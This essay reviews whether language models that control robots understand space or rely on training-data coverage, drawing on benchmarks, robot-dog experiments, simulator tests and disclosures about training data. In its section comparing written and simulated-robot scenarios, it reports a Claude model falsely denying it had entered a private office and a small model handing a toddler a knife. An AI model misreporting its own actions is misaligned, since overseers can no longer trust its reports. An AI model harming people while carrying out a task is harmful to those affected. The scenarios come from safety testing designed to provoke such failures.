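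Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into an index and ranks general-purpose language models first and second. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. The index measures strength as the odds of beating an older robot model, π0. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress, though a robot can make such a gain and still fail often. Playground reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

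Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continues, the top system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading physical benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. Forecasts about household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have one by 2020. Playground's projection is at least based on measured scores, but it extends a three-month trend over a year.

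### Project Fetch

Programming an unfamiliar robot also takes spatial skill, along with other skills. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's employees, none of them a robotics expert, spent a day getting robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to work with its model Claude and four to work without it. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), write software to move it, track its position, and make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

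The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the hardware, where the team without Claude had made no progress by lunch and received a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude had nearly solved the tracking problem in about the same time, but its map had the coordinates flipped, and it tried another method before returning to fix the error. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away.

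At the time, Anthropic's best model, Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of them in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself, apart from a researcher who plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved each command. The table shows the results, with Opus 4.7's times averaged over three trials.

| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
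|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Five tasks | not all finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the faster team on the four shared tasks. The comparison favors the model because the people were beginners and each team worked only once. Most of the timed work was also software engineering. Choosing the right way to connect to a camera, for example, requires knowledge of code and manuals, which language models have plenty of, so it is little evidence of spatial reasoning.

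Returning the ball to its starting point was the spatial part of the task. People using a controller could do it after some practice, by seeing how the ball had drifted after one push and correcting the next. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and made it push, but it controlled the pushes poorly and did not get the ball back. The 2025 teams had also failed to write a program that could do this, so the model did no worse than beginners at programming the task. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked, and Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could too, with more time and better supporting software.

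They also state that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. If so, the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 came from general improvements, mostly in programming, which is consistent with the tasks where the gain appeared.

### Housework in a simulator

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, had language models control a robot arm in its laboratory, in a test called AA-Robotics v0.1. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes its next test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which a model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a given tune on a toy piano, making a checkmate on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. The rules for success are exact. To make coffee, for instance, the robot must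 pour at least 150 ml of water through the filter and spill no more than 5%.

For each task, the model first practises in five different scenes and writes notes and code. It keeps only those files when it moves to ten new scenes, which differ in room, lighting, layout and details such as the tune. This tests whether the notes and code work beyond the rooms where the model practised, though the simulator and the robot stay the same.

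| | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The score includes partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra's failed attempts averaged about 26 points. The model succeeded every time on the piano, on an abacus and on a task that involved fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor belt. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol differ by only two successes, which is too few to rank one above the other.

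Success depended heavily on the task. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every scene without disturbing a package. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine. Chess and piano have rigid pieces and keys in regular positions, so a model that has located the board or keyboard can calculate the rest. The household chores are harder to calculate because a plate has to go between the prongs of a rack at the right angle, and laundry changes shape when the robot picks it up.

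### The same scenario in words and in a robot's body

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested the five latest publicly available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described a situation in text. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

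In a written scenario, the model reads that the person is a toddler and the object is a knife. A robot has to work out both facts from a camera, along with where it is and what it has just done. Suppose a model makes the right choice 98% of the time when it knows the situation, but recognises the situation from pictures only 80% of the time and otherwise follows the request. It will score 98% in text and about 78% as a robot. A good result on a written scenario is therefore evidence that a model knows what to do in a layout someone has described, but not that it can recover that layout from pictures. Commercial models showed the same gap on SpaceCast-Bench, where they did much better when they also had a room's 3D data as text.

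The reverse inference is also unsafe, because the robot version changes more than the source of information. The model has to operate controls, follow a long series of pictures and interpret computer graphics that may look unlike its training images. A control experiment could keep the robot and add a correct written description of the scene at every step. If the knife stayed in the drawer, misreading the pictures would be the cause.

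In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Poor perception may explain why it went in, but the denial was dishonest. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so neither figure is an estimate of how often such failures would happen in a home.

Tests on physical robot arms suggest that judgement can fail even when the instruction itself is dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 five deliberately hazardous orders in 300 trials of its RoboHarm benchmark. Robocurve counted 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model received each order 20 times, so that model refused that order every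 time and the other 14 combinations of model and order produced two refusals in total. Including MolmoAct2 makes the total look worse, since a model trained to output robot movements may have no practical way to refuse in words. Trials without a refusal also did not necessarily end in harm, because the arm may have failed to carry out the order.

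## Where the ability comes from: data coverage or spatial understanding

On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 with the same software. Training changed between the two models. If OpenAI added robot recordings and 3D exercises, data coverage may explain most of Astra's skill. If it didn't, the skill carried over from other kinds of training, as we would expect if Astra had spatial understanding.

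### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI left the form's box for other kinds of data unticked, and the document does not mention robot, 3D or simulation data.

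This does not rule out such data. A robot recording is video plus a list of numbers, so a developer could count it as video and text. A 3D scene can be written as a program, and the summary lists source code. OpenAI also writes that it and its vendors create data for "a wide variety of tasks", giving office work as the only example, and that it generates synthetic data where specialised data are scarce. The form has no section for simulated environments used in reinforcement learning.

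The million hours of video may also provide less 3D information than one would expect from that much footage. OpenAI states that it used audiovisual material partly in the form of captions, transcripts and other text. A model can get depth information from camera movement only if it receives the frames.

The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The launch announcement refers to "targeted training for professional environments". OpenAI has left open whether Astra learned from robot recordings, labelled 3D scenes or practice in simulators, and if so, how much.

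OpenAI had robot data. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) cites a Business Insider investigation of a San Francisco laboratory where about 100 people recorded robot data in three shifts. The laboratory opened in February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI collected the last of Astra's training data. It is unknown whether any of the laboratory's recordings were used to train Astra.

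OpenAI's explanation suggests that the skill was a surprise. In November 2026 the company disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, a spokesperson said that at the start of the year the researchers had expected to build robot control on models like Sora, OpenAI's video generator. General-purpose models then turned out to work on robots directly. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, reports that OpenAI skipped a planned step of transferring knowledge from an internal video model. However, OpenAI could have been surprised even if the training mixture included some robot data, and it was under pressure to cut costs when it gave this explanation.

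Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic attribute Claude's progress with robot dogs to "much more general scaling" and not to work on robotics. But the tasks were mostly software, so they provide little evidence about how Claude Opus 5.5 later learned to guide a gripper.

Google has disclosed the most about training data, but for specialised models. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind moved in early 2025 from its RT series to Gemini Robotics, which adapts the general Gemini model for controlling movement and reasoning about physical scenes. Google's 2025 technical report states that the control model trained on web documents, code, images and thousands of hours of demonstrations, which people recorded over 12 months by steering two-armed robots. These sources do not show what data the general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon learned from.

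### The argument from coverage

Wang Qian, founder of the Chinese company X Square Robot, rejects the idea that Astra's skill came as a by-product of other abilities. A week after the model's release, he said at a conference in Shanghai that current large models had already trained on a great deal of robot data. 赵 (2026), in *GPT-6能取代具身模型？*, reports his claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had been buying such data since early 2025, hiring roboticists and running small data factories of their own.

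Wang supports this by comparing robot control to other skills. He argues that models learned to program from large amounts of code and reliable ways to check it, not by getting better at conversation. Better programming did not automatically improve mathematics, and good video generators have not become good robot controllers. If a skill usually comes from training data for that skill, a sudden gain in robot control suggests that the model was trained on new robot data.

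He has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His company builds specialised robot models, and investors recently valued it at more than 20 billion yuan. It is worth much less if a general-purpose model can learn to control robots without robot data. He conceded that Astra shows the value of general data in pretraining, which some robotics companies had doubted. *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (胡, 2026) reported in November that several industry insiders also said OpenAI had bought robot data before Astra. The article names none of them, and buying the data does not show that OpenAI trained Astra on it.

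Data coverage could explain the ability even without robot data, though, since practice in 3D software may be enough. When a model builds a part in a design program, it specifies a position in numbers, looks at the resulting image and corrects the numbers. Steering a gripper by specifying positions follows the same loop, but the gripper is slower and less tolerant of errors. Computer use trains part of this loop too, because the model has to convert a location in an image into coordinates to click on. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small targets on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

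Chinese robotics companies disagree about which kind of training gave Astra its spatial ability, and neither side has inside evidence. According to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), some think OpenAI hired many annotators to build 3D models and label movement paths. Others credit programming. Li Tianyu of 源策未来 believes Astra used code to practise in virtual environments, with reinforcement learning, until it acquired some understanding of the 3D world.

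In Li's version, which falls between the two explanations, the skill comes from practice with virtual objects and would then have to carry over to real cups seen through a cheap camera. By the definition used here, that carry-over counts as some spatial understanding, no matter how much 3D practice came before it.

### What breadth, touch and recovery are worth

Evidence favours understanding only as far as understanding predicts it better than coverage does. In numbers,

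new odds = old odds × P(result if understanding) ÷ P(result if coverage)

An impressive result may be weak evidence of spatial understanding if data coverage could easily have produced it too. Suppose someone considers the two explanations equally likely, and the result would occur 90% of the time if the model understood space and 80% of the time if it relied on coverage. Seeing the result would raise the probability of spatial understanding from 50% to only 53%. If coverage would produce the result only 30% of the time, the probability would rise to 75%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that only one explanation is true, although both can be partly true.

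The most obvious argument that Astra has spatial understanding is the range of robots it can operate. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes tests on eight physical set-ups, including one and two arms, robot hands, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra could operate across this range, though its success depended heavily on the task. A model that had learned from recordings of a few common arms should have had more trouble with the other robots. Astra also deliberately moved a camera to get a view it needed for its next action.

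But in most set-ups Astra only names a gripper position, so the software makes these bodies look alike to the model. Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles itself. Galbot's paper *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* also distinguishes tests in which Astra's commands controlled the robot from tests in which a learned policy or whole-body controller shared the work. Astra's ability to control many different bodies is therefore good evidence that its skill concerns positions in space and not the movements of one kind of arm. Practice in 3D software would also teach this skill.

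Touch data is further from ordinary training data, since few people have put pictures of the pressure on a gripper's pads on the web. 徐 describes TacTalent, a Tsinghua University study in which researchers gave Astra such pictures and a few demonstrations. On the UniVTAC benchmark, average success rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%. Success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%, because Astra could tell from the two pads which way the key had jammed. Relating these pictures to a direction of force looks like spatial reasoning, although the demonstrations could have taught part of the relation.

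Xu Huazhe, who teaches at Tsinghua and runs a robotics company, tested a case that recordings are unlikely to contain. His team split the lower end of a flower's stem in two and asked Astra to put the flower into a vase. Astra pinched the halves together before inserting it. In 硅谷101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, Xu concludes that Astra's skill with robots is fundamentally an understanding of 3D. The example is good, but he gives no success rate.

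Other results point towards data coverage, such as the weak transfer of Astra's notes from demonstrations to new kinds of task. Astra sometimes adapted a demonstration, for example to a table 4 to 5 cm higher or lower than the recorded one. But in a trial set of household tasks without demonstrations, it had trouble working out how unfamiliar mechanisms operated and where to place its body.

A model that recovers from errors is not just replaying stored movements, but its ability could still come from data coverage in the sense that most people who favour that explanation mean. Models that write code or use a computer spend much of their training trying something, reading the result and trying again, so a model could learn to correct itself without learning much about space. Identifying what went wrong is better evidence of spatial understanding than trying again, and Astra is weaker at this,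 since it often fails to identify why an attempt went wrong or which condition is still unmet.

### Benchmarks newer than the model

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. New benchmarks are supposed to avoid this. OpenAI's model page for Astra lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so RoboDojo, which appeared in July, looks uncontaminated.

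The training summary makes that less certain. OpenAI's web crawl ended around May, but the company collected some data as late as 6 August, after RoboDojo's release. OpenAI also trains on some conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, unless users opt out, so people who used these products to work on a benchmark may have passed on parts of it. RoboDojo also includes at least one older task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, which had been a standard exercise in robot-learning papers for years. Astra did far better at it than every specialised model.

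OpenAI's work with the cybersecurity test ExploitBench suggests how much prior exposure to test material can affect results. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen the software flaws behind the test, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
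| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The new version may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Astra still led Sol on the fresh material, and it would be useful to know whether its 3D skill also holds up on such material. An equivalent test in design software would use parts that engineers drew after August 2026. LIBERO-GeoMotion comes close for robots because researchers made its tasks after Astra's release, but Astra's low score on it has more than one possible cause.

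### Why stronger models do better

Each new generation of general-purpose models has controlled robots better than the last, at several companies at once. People who attribute this to spatial understanding take it as a sign that the skill grows with general intelligence. But the generations differ in more than size.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and that it was the first model whose training other models supervised to a significant degree. Astra also had new training for professional software. Any of these could have produced the jump. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose just as abruptly, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra. That favours a general improvement over one confined to robots, but practice in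 interactive environments would help with both robot tasks and puzzles.

Timing doesn't show which explanation is right either. If Wang is right that several companies began buying robot data in early 2025, their models would improve together for that reason. The same would happen if Anthropic's account holds for its newer models, because all of them were scaling up.

### Whether "understanding" means more than generalising

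Boris Power, who leads applied research at OpenAI, wrote three days after Astra's release that spatial reasoning had been one of the last areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that the gap was gone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026). The scores on unfamiliar viewpoints and precise insertion don't support so broad a claim. He was also judging the model by what it does, and people have long disputed whether that is the right way to judge understanding.

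Alan Turing proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines think with the question of whether a machine's answers can pass for a person's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs if treating it as though it did reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is no further fact to look for. By this standard, a model understands space if it handles new rooms, cameras and objects as well as a person does.

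In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. The machine would pass a conversational test of intelligence by looking up its answers, so Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent also depends on how it produces its behaviour. Kenneth Craik had already suggested what the right process might be in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He thought people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before acting.

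No robot controller could work like Block's machine, which looks up a stored response to every possible situation. Ten objects on a table, each in one of 10,000 places, can be arranged in 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ways, while Astra's training included billions of images. A model could still manage without an internal layout of the scene by combining what it had learned from similar scenes. This is quite feasible when it only has to locate one cup, because training data can cover 10,000 positions, but much harder when the answer depends on many objects together. Picking up a cup is therefore a poor test of understanding, whichever standard one prefers.

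The inner-model standard is too strict if it demands an accurate map. Stevens and Coupe found in 1978 that most people place San Diego west of Reno, because California lies west of Nevada. San Diego is actually east of Reno. People evidently store some locations by region and infer the rest, but few would conclude from this that they don't understand space.

In practice the two standards mostly differ in what they let a tester predict. Suppose two models both score 90% on every test so far, but one computes its answers from a layout and the other relies on many tricks, such as treating the higher of two objects as farther away. The behavioural standard rates them equally until somebody finds a case where their answers differ. A tester who understood the mechanism, from probes and from interventions like those on Othello-GPT, would know where to look for that case. "Genuine understanding"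 adds something to broad generalisation if it is a claim about a mechanism that predicts performance on tests nobody has run yet. If it means more than that, no experiment described here could detect it.

### Experiments that could decide

The cleanest experiment would train two copies of an open model from scratch. One would get the normal mixture of data. The other would get the same amount of data, but with other material in place of 3D code, design files, generated spatial questions, simulator output and robot recordings. Both would then control the same robot arm through the same software. If the second copy did nearly as well, training on spatial data could not explain the skill.

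So far, researchers have removed spatial examples from training data only on a small scale. The model trained to build engineering parts lost much of its accuracy on the ten families of parts left out of its training, while Othello-GPT still performed well without a quarter of the possible openings. Both experiments kept the other examples of the task, so neither shows what happens when a model has almost no spatial training data. Any filter would also miss some spatial data, because ordinary text is full of directions and measurements.

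The experiment would take less compute if it started from one pretrained model and repeated only the post-training, with and without computer use and 3D software. OpenAI could run this version on Astra's predecessor checkpoints, and it would separate the two changes that outsiders find hardest to tell apart.

Researchers can test a finished model in altered worlds without access to its training. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with text. Among other changes, they swapped the compass directions in descriptions of rooms, and they checked that the model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually stayed above chance but did clearly worse than under the normal rules. In robotics, Zhang and colleagues turned Astra's pictures upside down and reversed its coordinates, and Astra often adapted.

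A stronger test would change the geometry itself. In an ordinary picture, distant things look smaller. A simulator could draw them larger instead:

width in pixels = 1000 × true width × distance in metres

Suppose a test used a world where an object's apparent size grew in proportion to its distance. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a box 0.1 m wide and 2 m away would span 200 pixels. A model that kept the ordinary rule would calculate 1000 × 0.1 ÷ 200 and place the box at 0.5 m. A box actually at 0.5 m would span 50 pixels, and the same model would place it at 2 m. Because these errors are predictable, a tester could distinguish them from confusion. The tester would first give Astra the rule and some practice, and would do the same for a group of people, because people might also find such a world hard. A model that adapted quickly would be reasoning with geometry. Failure would be weaker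 evidence, since someone can understand ordinary space without being able to reason under different rules.

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training data, if they have the data. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025 for its open language models, finds passages in the training text that match an output word for word. It would be of little use for a robot command, because the exact coordinates would rarely occur anywhere. Influence functions are better suited to this. They estimate how much more likely a given answer would become if one training document had counted slightly more:

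influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here each g is the direction of weight change that makes the model fit that text worse, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. A document scores highly if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the model fit the answer better.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two language models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential documents, but the answers to simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, usually did not. The influential documents for the mathematics problems tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, and the same documents were influential for many different questions.

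The equivalent for a robot would trace a successful grasp back to the training documents that most influenced it. If those were recordings of arms picking up similar cups, data coverage would be the better explanation. If they were design scripts, geometry lessons and descriptions of rooms, that would suggest the model had put together a general method from material about other things. No one seems to have published such a trace for a spatial answer or a robot command. For Astra, only OpenAI has the weights and the data to make one.
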